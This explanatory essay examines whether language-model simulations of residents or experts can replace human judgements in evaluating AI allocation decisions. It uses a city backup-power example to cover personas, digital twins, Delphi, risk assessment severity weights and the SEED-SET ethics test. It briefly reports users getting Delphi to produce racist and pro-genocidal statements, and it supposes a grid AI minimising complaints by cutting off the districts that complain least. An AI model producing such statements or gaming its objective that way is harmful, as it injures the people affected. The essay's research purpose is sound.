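# Can simulated human feedback stand in for real human judgements of AI moral decisions?

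## What is simulated human feedback, and what is it asked to replace?

Simulated human feedback means using a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers written prompts, to estimate what people would say if asked. Social scientists and market researchers use it to imitate survey respondents. Developers of AI systems use it more narrowly, to estimate whether people would accept the choices their systems make that harm, benefit or rank people. They use a model because asking enough people is slow and expensive.

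Suppose a city has twenty districts but, in a shortage, only enough backup electricity for five. An AI system picks the five, and the company that owns it wants to know before launch whether residents would find its choices fair. According to *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024), grid operators have traditionally decided whom to cut off on technical grounds such as stability and power losses, and a rule that minimises losses on the lines tends to cut remote places before near ones. A fairness rule does not settle the question either. In *Sharing the Load* (2022), a study of power cuts that prevent wildfires, one method of evening out the cuts between places raised the total amount cut by 30 per cent, apparently because the optimiser cut more everywhere to narrow the gaps. Residents could reasonably disagree about whether everyone should lose a little more or a few should lose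 a lot.

### Why simulate at all

The company could survey residents, and for a handful of cases it should. But there are 15,504 ways to choose five districts out of twenty, and about 120 million ways to pair those allocations and ask which is better (a pairwise comparison). A panel of residents could judge only a tiny fraction of them. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in ethics tests that included a power grid, because of limits like these and because experts are expensive and unbiased ones are hard to find. People also lose attention during a long survey, whereas a model can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, as Dillion, Tandon and colleagues point out in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*

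Simulating feedback saves a lot of money. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times, making 60,360 simulated respondents, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions for each one. Nineteen of the questions asked whether some behaviour is ever justifiable. Asking the questions in small batches cost about $604 and took 335 hours of running time, while asking them all in a single prompt cost about $302 and took 50 hours. The cost per simulated respondent was therefore about one cent with small batches and half a cent with a single prompt.

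Some questions are also unpleasant or harmful to ask people. An ethics board might well refuse to let researchers ask families, after a deadly blackout, whose ventilator should have lost power first. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, list the freedom to pose such scenarios as an advantage of simulation. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, mention access to groups that are hard to recruit. This second advantage is limited, because people who are hard to survey may also be scarce in the text that trained the model. For example, Dillion and colleagues think a language model cannot reproduce the judgements of the Hadza of Tanzania at all.

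The company's risk depends on how it uses the results. Hullman and colleagues describe some researchers who check a model against people in one setting and then let it replace people in a related one, and others who use simulation to decide what is worth asking and then ask people. For the grid, the more cautious practice would be to use the model to search the 15,504 allocations for a few dozen that look contentious, and then ask residents about those. If the model is wrong, the company will miss some bad cases, but if it never consults residents, it will base its decision to launch on the model's errors.

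### How a language model produces a judgement

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

the probability of the nth token given all the tokens before it. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not; put "eat" in place of "come" and the order reverses. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which likelier words occupy more sides.

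To get a judgement from this procedure, a researcher writes a prompt that makes a judgement the likely continuation. Schröder and colleagues describe a prompt with three parts: the person or group to imitate, the case, and the questionnaire. For the grid, the prompt might describe a retired resident of an outlying district, state that the system has supplied the hospital's district and four others near the power station, and ask for a rating from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair). Most of the probability should then fall on the digits 1 to 7. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "2", 0.5 to "3" and 0.3 to "4". A single draw returns one of these ratings, and many draws return a mixture that averages about 3.1. That mixture reflects the model's probabilities for the next token, and only a comparison with real residents could show whether it matches the spread of opinion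 among retired residents of outlying districts.

Researchers can extract a model's answer in several ways, and the method affects the result. They can read off the probabilities of the first token, force the model to pick one of the permitted options, have it write out a percentage for each option, or let it answer freely and then have it classify its own text. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods on political questions, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers. Forcing a choice best matched individual people's answers on most surveys, while asking for percentages best matched the distribution of answers within groups. The study also varied the answer scale, reversing the options or labelling them with letters, which ought to make no difference. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the larger models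 scored 0.27 across these variants with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with forced choice. Disagreement across the variants is a failure of reliability, the degree to which a method gives the same answer when repeated. The company could get a different verdict on the same blackout if "unfair" were listed before "fair".

### Four ways to simulate a judgement

The simplest method is a direct question, in which the researcher presents a case and asks the model for a rating without describing a person in the prompt. Dillion and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 sixteen example scenarios, then asked it to rate 464 other short moral scenarios, such as stealing a parking space. A direct question needs almost no data about residents, but Dillion and colleagues warn that the model can in effect act as only a single participant.

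A persona prompt supplies the missing person, as a description of someone for the model to answer as. Argyle and colleagues took the attributes of thousands of participants in American surveys, wrote each set up as a short first-person backstory (ideology, party, race, sex, income, age), and had the model GPT-3 continue the text. They called the resulting population a silicon sample. The method needs a good description of the real population, because the internet text that trained the model does not contain the residents of any city in their true proportions. Argyle and colleagues therefore draw the backstories from a representative survey, so that the estimate becomes

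P(answer) = Σ P(answer | backstory) × P(backstory),

where the sum runs over all backstories, the model supplies the first factor and the survey supplies the second. If 30 per cent of the city's residents rent flats in outlying districts, so should 30 per cent of the personas. This repairs the proportions and nothing else. A model that misjudges how such renters feel about blackouts will go on misjudging them, now with the correct weight.

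*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) applies the method to public policy by having simulated adults, with backgrounds taken from an OECD survey of skills, evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. A persona can also be a role, such as the manager of the city's hospital. A simulated stakeholder is a model that judges on behalf of a group affected by the system or responsible for it. The description of a role need not be based on survey data, so the researcher's own idea of what hospital managers want can easily slip in.

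The prompt for a digital twin contains one particular person's own words or answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt, and in one version they added the person's survey answers. Peng and colleagues built their twins from answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics, which took each participant about 145 minutes over four rounds. On new questions, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of their human counterparts, at 0.20 on average. The profiles are expensive to collect, and claims about savings can leave out that expense; *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human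 Measurement?* (2026) acknowledges that its own efficiency calculations do. A company that wanted twins of a thousand residents would first have to conduct a thousand long interviews, and it could use those interviews to ask the residents about the grid directly.

Fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt. The trainer shows the model a case, checks the model's probability for the answer a person chose, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that answer more likely. The trainer repeats this over a very large set of human answers.

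Delphi is the best-known example for moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. These judgements came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi takes a short description and returns a short verdict. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations held back from training, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 without this training.

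Centaur predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, much as Delphi predicts their everyday moral judgements. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B on them. They froze the original parameters, added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total, and trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the wording of the instructions. For participants outside the training data, the average negative log-likelihood (a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the person chose) fell from 0.58 to 0.44. This means that the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56 to about 64 per cent. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur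 also captured people's behaviour in a moral decision task, no version of which was in the training data.

Neither model in its current form would meet the grid company's needs. Delphi was trained on situations like ignoring a phone call from one's boss, and its output is a phrase that isn't tied to any population. Centaur's data come mostly from Western, educated and rich participants and largely lack information on age, personality or income, so it had little basis for learning to distinguish between types of resident. The company could fine-tune a model, but that would take a lot of data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites one project that used 3,362 questions with 70,000 pairs of groups and responses, and another that used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people.

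### Five things a simulation may have to reproduce

"Does the simulation match people?" can mean at least five things, and the answer can be yes for one and no for another. Suppose the company has two plans. One supplies the hospital's district first and leaves the outlying districts without power, and the other rotates the supply among districts. If asked, residents would rate the hospital plan 4.0 on average and the rotation plan 4.4, on the 1-to-7 scale.

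If the simulation returns 5.0 and 5.4, it ranks the two plans correctly, but both averages are a full point too high. This is harmless if the company only wants to pick the better plan. If it launches only plans that average at least 4.5, however, both will pass even though residents would reject them. A correlation coefficient, the usual measure of agreement over many cases, does not detect this error, because adding one point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. If the simulation instead returns 4.3 and 4.2, each figure is within 0.3 of the true average, but the ranking is reversed and the company picks the wrong plan. It can make the same mistake when comparing two AI systems.

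The average also hides how much people disagree. The hospital plan's 4.0 could mean that every resident answered 4, or that half answered 7 and half, who strongly object, answered 1. A simulation that gives every resident a 4 would match the average in both cases but miss the conflict in the second. Lam and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Singapore. GPT-5.4 reproduced average opinions moderately well but understated how much people differ, and its pattern of which opinions go together bore little resemblance to the human one.

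Predicting one person's answer is harder still. A simulation could give half the residents a 7 and half a 1, as in life, and assign every rating to the wrong person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured the gap between predicting typical and individual answers, using 14,000 personas, each built from a real respondent to a European survey. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated 0.59 with the typical human answer for the profile and 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Some of that gap is unavoidable with this amount of information, because the profile accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in human answers. Even someone who knew the typical answer for every profile would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with individuals. The model was well below that limit, and Suchecki and Florès's explanation is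 that its answers depend on the profile far more than real people's answers do. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, so a simulation that lacks them can still predict averages well.

Scores for individual accuracy need to be compared with a baseline. Peng and colleagues divide the distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the width of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on the seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure across their studies, so a vendor who offered the grid company "75 per cent accuracy" would be offering only about 12 percentage points more than random answers achieved.

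A simulation that predicted every resident's rating correctly would also get the average, the ranking and the spread right, but it could still miss the reasons. Two residents may both rate the hospital plan 2, one because people on home dialysis live in the outlying districts and the other because those districts pay the same tariff as everyone else. Home batteries for the dialysis patients would satisfy the first resident and leave the second still angry. The company needs to know the reasons to decide what to change, and those reasons also affect what people will say about the next case. Models readily produce reasons, and Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who treat a model's written justification as support for the simulation. This support is weak because the model generates the justification by the same next-token procedure as the rating. A plausible paragraph about dialysis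 shows that such text is likely, but doesn't show that dialysis is why the residents object.

### What people judge and what is right

All five targets concern what people judge. The company could check any forecast of the ratings by running the survey, at least for a fixed question and population. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting something countable, such as the ballots for a candidate, from measuring public opinion, which he considers much fuzzier. The number of residents who would tick "unfair" on a given form is countable, but it is less clear whether people who had never thought about backup power held an opinion before the form arrived.

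A survey can show whether residents approve of the hospital plan, but not whether the plan is fair. Eighty per cent of residents might approve of a plan that leaves the same poor district without power every time, and the people who live there might still have a just complaint.

Jiang and colleagues draw this line for Delphi, which they designed to predict people's judgements. They released the training data without endorsing the judgements in it as correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of the work, objects that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's public launch gave the objection some force. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website first described Delphi as a "moral machine", visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal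 statements, and a disclaimer followed within days. Part of the trouble is that "It's wrong" reads as a verdict, even when it is meant as a forecast that most American crowdworkers would call something wrong. The grid company can avoid at least this confusion by wording its results as forecasts.

The company cannot use grammar to tell when residents are mistaken. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem when they tested Delphi for prejudice. They gave it about 8,000 statements that people of one group or another have a particular human right. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, most often where the people were poor or homeless. To count these answers as errors, the researchers needed a standard from outside the crowdworkers' judgements, and they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They cite the philosopher John Rawls on the need for such a standard. In 1951 Rawls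 proposed to find moral principles by collecting many people's judgements of cases, and he later held that principles of justice must also be able to overrule those judgements. A company that finds its residents content with the dark district likewise needs a standard from outside its survey.

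## Where do moral judgements enter a probabilistic risk assessment of an AI system?

The grid company can learn from residents' ratings which allocations people would accept, but not how often an allocation would go wrong. To estimate that, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways a system can cause harm and estimate the probability and severity of each. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to estimate the chances of events that could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version for general-purpose AI systems.

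A probabilistic risk assessment needs factual estimates, such as how often a city runs short of power, and value judgements, such as how much worse it is to black out a hospital than a shopping street. Developers can ask a language model for either. Models have done fairly well at some of the factual estimates, but this is weak evidence that they can supply the value judgements.

### From hazard to risk score

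The assessor first lists hazards, meaning features of the system or its surroundings that could lead to harm. One hazard for the grid system is an out-of-date map that shows the hospital at its old address. Another is a scoring rule that gives too little weight to medical users. This step already requires a value judgement, because the assessor must decide what counts as harm, and to whom. If only deaths and damaged equipment count, the list will leave out the grievance of a district that loses power in every shortage.

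Next the assessor traces the paths from hazard to harm. An event tree runs forward from a starting event: a shortage occurs, the system picks five districts, the hospital's district is or isn't among them, and a human operator does or doesn't step in. A fault tree runs backward from the harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine the branches with two main rules. Where every step has to happen, the probabilities multiply. Where any one of several independent causes is enough, the chance that at least one occurs is

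1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose the city has a 0.2 chance of a shortage in any year. In a shortage, the old map has a 0.006 chance of making the system cut off the hospital's district, and the scoring rule has a 0.004 chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.994 × 0.996, or about 0.01. If the operator misses such a mistake half the time, the yearly chance of cutting power to the hospital's district is about 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001.

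All these inputs are estimates of fact, but they are easy to get wrong. An operator who relies on the same out-of-date map will miss the map's mistakes nearly every time instead of half the time, which raises the yearly chance to about 0.0016.

The assessor then gives each harm a severity, multiplies it by the harm's probability, adds up the products and compares the total with a tolerance, the most risk that someone will accept. For example, according to Murray and colleagues, American aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but no engineering result shows that the limit should be once in a billion hours rather than once in a hundred million.

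Adding up the products also involves a value judgement about who bears the risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma describes a case in which one of two people will unavoidably be harmed. Tossing a coin between them seems fairer than picking one, yet the expected harm is the same either way. By the same arithmetic, cutting off the same poor district in every shortage scores no worse than rotating the cuts among districts, provided each cut does equal damage.

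| Step | Estimate of fact | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| List hazards | What the system could do | Which effects count as harm, and to whom |
| Trace paths | How one event leads to another | Which paths deserve the effort |
| Estimate probabilities | How likely each step is | None in principle |
| Assign severities | How many people lose power, for how long, with what injuries | How bad those effects are compared with others |
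| Combine | Whether the events are independent | Whether only the total matters, or also who bears it |
| Compare with a tolerance | Whether the risk is below the limit | Where the limit should be |

### The version for AI

Traditional risk assessment suits power infrastructure. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, engineers can draw the generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and further training can change how it behaves. There is also little history, which is why, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), early AI risk models have to rely heavily on experts' estimates.

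Wisakanto and colleagues try to make up for this by searching for hazards more systematically. Their assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while the rest stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from incompetence, such as misreading a map, and from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted. For example, a grid system might minimize complaints by cutting power to the districts whose residents complain least.

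Assessors have no sound basis for giving exact probabilities for unprecedented events, so they choose from bands, most of which span a factor of ten. Severity has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and a table converts each combination of probability band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9. Two further rules are value judgements in favour of caution. If several scenarios concern the same part of the system, the report card shows the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios don't lower the rating. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate.

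The definitions of the severity levels assign moral weights to different harms. The first level starts at one death, $10 million of damage, or 300 people out of work for a year. The second starts at 20 deaths, $200 million or 6,000 people out of work, and the third at 700 deaths, $7 billion or 200,000 people out of work. An assessor who uses these levels treats one death as about as bad as 300 people losing a year's work. Wisakanto and colleagues obtained the higher death thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, and so on). They chose the starting point to give a practical scale, then matched the other harms to the deaths using their own judgement, which may be reasonable.

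When Murray and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks, they measured harm only in US dollars, so an attack that delays surgery counts only for its economic cost.

### How a severity weight can reverse a choice

Suppose the company has to choose between two policies. Policy A has the yearly chance of 0.001, worked out above, of cutting power to the hospital district, and the company gives that outcome a severity of 100. Policy B protects the hospital but has a 0.02 chance of a brief ordinary outage, with a severity of 4. Then

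risk of A = 0.001 × 100 = 0.10

risk of B = 0.02 × 4 = 0.08

and B is better. Now suppose the company takes the first severity from simulated residents, who put it at 70. A scores 0.07, and the company chooses A, although nothing about the grid has changed.

B's outage is 20 times as likely as A's, so the choice depends on whether the hospital blackout is more than 20 times as bad as B's outage. If the severities are 100 and 4, it is 25 times as bad, and if they are 70 and 4, it is 17.5 times as bad. Multiplying both severities by the same number does not change the choice, but adding the same number to both can reverse it. If simulated residents rate each severity two points too high, at 102 and 6 instead of 100 and 4, A scores 0.102 and B scores 0.12, which reverses the choice.

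This makes a risk score more sensitive to rating errors than a simple ranking is. A ranking stays correct when every rating is a point too high, but here B's larger probability magnifies the error in its severity. Ratings from 1 to 7 are also a poor source of severity weights, because a 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 3. The company would do better to ask residents how many brief outages would be as bad as one hospital blackout.

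Wide bands do not help with a choice this close. Suppose the hospital blackout would kill 20 people and the brief outage would cost $10 million. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the blackout (the bottom edge of its band) and a 1 in 50 chance of the outage are both risk level 4.

Because the two scores are so close, the wrong choice would make little difference to the total. But the company would still have accepted a rare and deadly failure to avoid a more frequent nuisance, when the residents' real weights favoured the other option.

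### Language models as risk experts

Experts take a long time to estimate probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to save some of that time by using simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model needed figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage.

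Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the figures for one model, which covers a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They followed a Delphi process (unrelated to Delphi, the model trained on moral judgements), in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, the full ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale. The nine models together required thousands of estimates, so the team wrote five personas of cybersecurity specialists and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates as each of them.

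On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The model multiplies these quantities together, so the gaps compound. Three figures that are each 60 per cent lower give a product about a sixteenth of the size. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

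The simulated experts also differed less among themselves than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas. The simulated experts sometimes rated a more capable AI as less dangerous, which should not happen, since the prompt stated that it could also do all the easier tasks.

Simulated estimates could agree with those of the nine people and still be wrong. One of the nine gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers without AI, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all of them could be far from the truth. In an earlier test that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, the simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, but this did not show which group was right. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers a better check because it compares simulated panels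 with verifiable quantities from three cybersecurity benchmarks, as well as with human experts. It reports encouraging results.

### Why good probabilities do not imply good moral weights

Even if simulated experts came to match the best human forecasters, that would not show that they can supply severity weights. Events can show that a probability estimate was wrong. A hospital blackout with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is too rare to check by waiting, but the company can test the steps that lead to it by counting shortages and operators' mistakes. Counting outages, however, could not show that the severity of a hospital blackout is 100 rather than 70.

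Averaging also works differently for probabilities and severity weights. If five experts give different estimates of the chance of a shortage, at most one is right, and an average may cancel some of their errors. People who disagree about severity may not be making any error. Suppose 60 per cent of residents put the hospital blackout at 100, and the other 40 per cent, who live far from the hospital and lose power most often, put it at 25. The average is 70, so the company chooses A, although the 60 per cent would choose B by their own weights. The company could use the average, follow the majority, or give more say to the people at greatest risk, and a more accurate simulation would not settle which of these is fair.

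The SaferAI comparison gives some reason for caution about simulated severity weights. The simulated experts did well on probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 1, but much worse on open-ended quantities, and severity weights are also open-ended. This is only an analogy because the study did not test moral weights, but it gives no support for trusting a simulated severity weight of 70.

A defender of simulation could answer that the company can make a severity weight a matter of fact by defining it as the average figure residents would give. The simulated 70 is then a forecast, and a survey could show that the real average is 100. This is a good answer, but it changes what evidence the company needs. Success at predicting cyberattacks is little evidence that such a forecast is accurate, so the company needs comparisons between simulated and real moral judgements. Someone still has to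 decide that the average resident should set the weight.

### One choice or a thousand

Multiplying severity by probability also assumes a particular attitude to risk. Thoma describes an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a system that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They can value every life equally and still accept a lower average to avoid the risk of saving nobody.

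A designer might instead settle a hundred independent cases like this at once. The cautious policy of always choosing the first accident then looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

Whether a system may be cautious about risk or should go by average outcomes depends on whom it acts for, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. If the system stands in for the person who would otherwise have faced the single choice, such as a driver or a local rescue coordinator, it should be able to share that person's caution. If it stands in for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of choices, it should go by average outcomes. Thoma finds serious drawbacks either way. Cautious systems will almost certainly save fewer people overall. Systems that go by average outcomes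 will sometimes act against the considered judgement of the people who use them, and it seems unfair to hold those people responsible for the result.

With the severity of 70, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.08 in the grid example. A city's grid operator could accept both scores and still choose B, to rule out a blackout at the hospital. A vendor that runs the system in 1,000 cities would expect about one hospital blackout a year under A, or about 20 brief outages under B. The vendor might choose A because its expected total severity is 70 rather than 80. But looking at all the cities together can also make A seem less acceptable. A national regulator might reject a policy that cuts power to one hospital district a year on average, even if a single city would tolerate its own yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

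The aggregate argument for A is also much weaker than the one for going to the second accident. Hospital blackouts are so rare that they do not average out even across 1,000 cities, and A would have the lower total in only about six years out of ten. The vendor would need roughly 280,000 city-years of operation before A had a 99 per cent chance of having the lower total. This calculation assumes, as Thoma's examples do, that the cases are independent. If every city runs the same software with the same fault, a single heatwave could black out a dozen hospitals, and adding cities would do little to average out the risk.

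Anyone who collects moral judgements, from people or from models, therefore has to decide which of these choices to ask about. Between 2016 and 2020 the Moral Machine, a website run by MIT, gathered people's answers to dilemmas that a self-driving car might face. As Thoma observes in a shorter essay, its questions concerned one car at a time and left out uncertainty. The grid company would make the same choice if it asked simulated residents about a single blackout in their own city. Residents might answer differently about a policy for 1,000 cities, and a simulation that matches their answers about the single blackout may not match their answers about the policy.

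## How do automated ethics tests use simulated stakeholders?

The choice of cases limits what an ethics test can find. The grid company cannot examine all 15,504 allocations, and most of a random sample would be uninformative. In an automated ethics test, a program picks the cases and a language model responds in place of a person. The model may judge outcomes on behalf of a group, or it may play a user who talks to the AI system while a model grades what happens.

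SEED-SET, which Parashar and colleagues developed at MIT with the defence company Saab, uses a model as the judge. Their experiments give good evidence that SEED-SET finds cases that fit a stated preference, but very little evidence that real stakeholders hold that preference.

### Scenarios, outcomes and hidden preferences

SEED-SET describes each test with three quantities. The scenario x is a list of numbers that sets up the case, the outcomes y are measurements of what happened, and the preference z is a single number for how much a stakeholder likes those outcomes. For the grid company, x could be an allocation of backup power, y could be the cost and the number of people without electricity in each district, and z could be the hospital manager's opinion of the result. A simulation can compute y from x, but nobody can measure z directly, so SEED-SET infers it from choices.

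This set-up assumes that stakeholders judge a scenario only by its measured outcomes. That makes preferences easier to learn, because in the larger power-grid experiment x contains 40 numbers and y only four. But unmeasured outcomes cannot affect the judgement. If the company doesn't record which districts lost power last time, a stakeholder who sees only y cannot object that the same district has lost power again. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list of outcomes can make the test inaccurate. They also assume that stakeholders report their preferences truthfully and that these preferences stay fixed. Those assumptions might not hold for a resident who has just looked at fifty blackouts.

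SEED-SET uses Gaussian processes to predict outcomes and preferences in untested cases. A Gaussian process starts from a few known points and estimates the values elsewhere, assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs. Suppose a plan with four batteries costs $4 million and a plan with six costs $6 million. The process might predict about $5 million for five batteries, with little uncertainty, but its estimate for twenty would be much more uncertain. Formally, it treats the unknown values as jointly normal. The mean is the prediction, and a function called the kernel sets how closely the values at any two inputs are correlated.

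One Gaussian process, g, predicts y from x and learns from simulation runs. Another, h, predicts z from y and learns from pairwise comparisons. Exact calculations with n observations take time proportional to n³, so SEED-SET summarises the data with m representative points, which makes the time proportional to nm². With 10,000 observations and 100 points, this cuts computation by a factor of about 10,000.

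OpenAI's GPT-4o makes the comparisons. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the measured outcomes of two scenarios and a criterion for choosing between them, and it answers "1" or "2". SEED-SET treats the answer as a noisy sign of the hidden preference, using a formula called a probit likelihood:

P(outcome 1 preferred) = Φ( (h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and λ is the amount of noise in the answers. If the two preferences are equal, the probability is 0.5. If h is 0.8 higher for outcome 1 and √2 λ equals 1, the probability is about 0.79. After each answer, SEED-SET updates h to fit the choices so far. The probability depends only on differences in h, so adding 10 to every preference changes nothing. These numbers therefore cannot serve directly as severity weights in a risk assessment.

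### Choosing the next test

SEED-SET gives each candidate scenario a value,

V(x) = I(g_x; y | D) + E[ I(h_y; z | D) + E(h_y) ],

and tests the candidates with the highest values. D is the data collected so far, g_x is the outcome model's estimate at x, and h_y is the preference model's estimate at y. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which one observation should reduce uncertainty about something else. The real outcomes of an untested scenario are unknown, so the outer E takes an average over the outcomes that g predicts.

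The term I(g_x; y | D) favours scenarios whose outcomes are hard to predict. The project's explainer, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, writes it as

½ Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ² / η²),

where σⱼ is the uncertainty about outcome j and η is the measurement noise. With natural logarithms, an outcome whose uncertainty is three times the noise adds about 1.15 to the total, and one whose uncertainty is a tenth of the noise adds about 0.005. A near-copy of a plan that SEED-SET has already tested therefore scores close to zero on this term.

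I(h_y; z | D) gives higher scores to scenarios where the stakeholder's verdict is hard to predict. If the stakeholder has always chosen the cheaper of two otherwise equal plans, another such comparison gives SEED-SET little new information. A choice between a cheap plan that neglects rural areas and an expensive one that serves them could provide much more.

E(h_y), the expected preference, steers the search towards outcomes that the stakeholder probably prefers, so that SEED-SET doesn't use its whole budget on cases that are informative but irrelevant to the criterion.

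In the power-grid experiment, the search began with ten random comparisons. In each later round, SEED-SET picked two scenarios together, simulated both, prompted GPT-4o to choose between their outcomes and updated its models.

### Power grids, fires and routes

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on three main tasks. For each task, they put a criterion in the prompt and wrote a simple formula to score the cases the search found.

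| Task | What varies | Outcomes measured | What the model should prefer | Scoring formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Sites and settings of local energy units | Fairness, cost, priority, resilience | High priority, then low cost | Priority − 0.5 × cost |
| Fire rescue | Positions of buildings and density of trees | Chemical damage, fire damage, risk of spread | High chemical damage and risk of spread | Chemical damage + risk of spread |
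| Routing | Start and destination | Closeness to pedestrians and schools, route length | Routes that are long and close to pedestrians and schools | Closeness + length |

The power-grid task used two standard test networks, one with 5 buses (junctions where lines, generators and customers connect) and one with 30. On the larger network, a scenario consisted of 20 yes-or-no decisions about where to install units such as batteries and solar inverters, and 20 limits on reactive power, which helps hold voltages steady. "Fairness" meant how even the voltages were across the network, though a resident may mean something else by the word. "Priority" meant how well a plan served rural or underserved buses.

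The main baselines were random sampling, a single Gaussian process that predicted preference directly from the scenario, and two versions of a method that learns a boundary between preferred and rejected cases. SEED-SET scored highest on both networks. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small network but failed on the large one, where it had to learn from 40 inputs at once. The boundary-learning methods failed on both networks.

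Those last two were weak competitors because their designers built them to predict choices accurately, whereas SEED-SET looks for high-scoring cases. One of them also needed the scoring formula as an input. Parashar and colleagues mention that this method searched quickly at one setting, but the main comparison shows a different setting. Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration, which also separates outcomes from preferences, was a closer competitor. On the small network, the best of its four versions improved much as SEED-SET did but levelled off at a lower score.

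In the fire task, a drone circled a built-up area and decided for each building whether to spray a toxic retardant or keep looking. The search had to handle 30 inputs, only 9 of which affected the result. Parashar and colleagues removed parts of V(x) to see what each contributed. The search did best with all three terms, slightly worse with only the expected preference, and worst with only the two information terms. In the routing task, SEED-SET beat random sampling and the single Gaussian process, which got stuck on cases that were only locally best.

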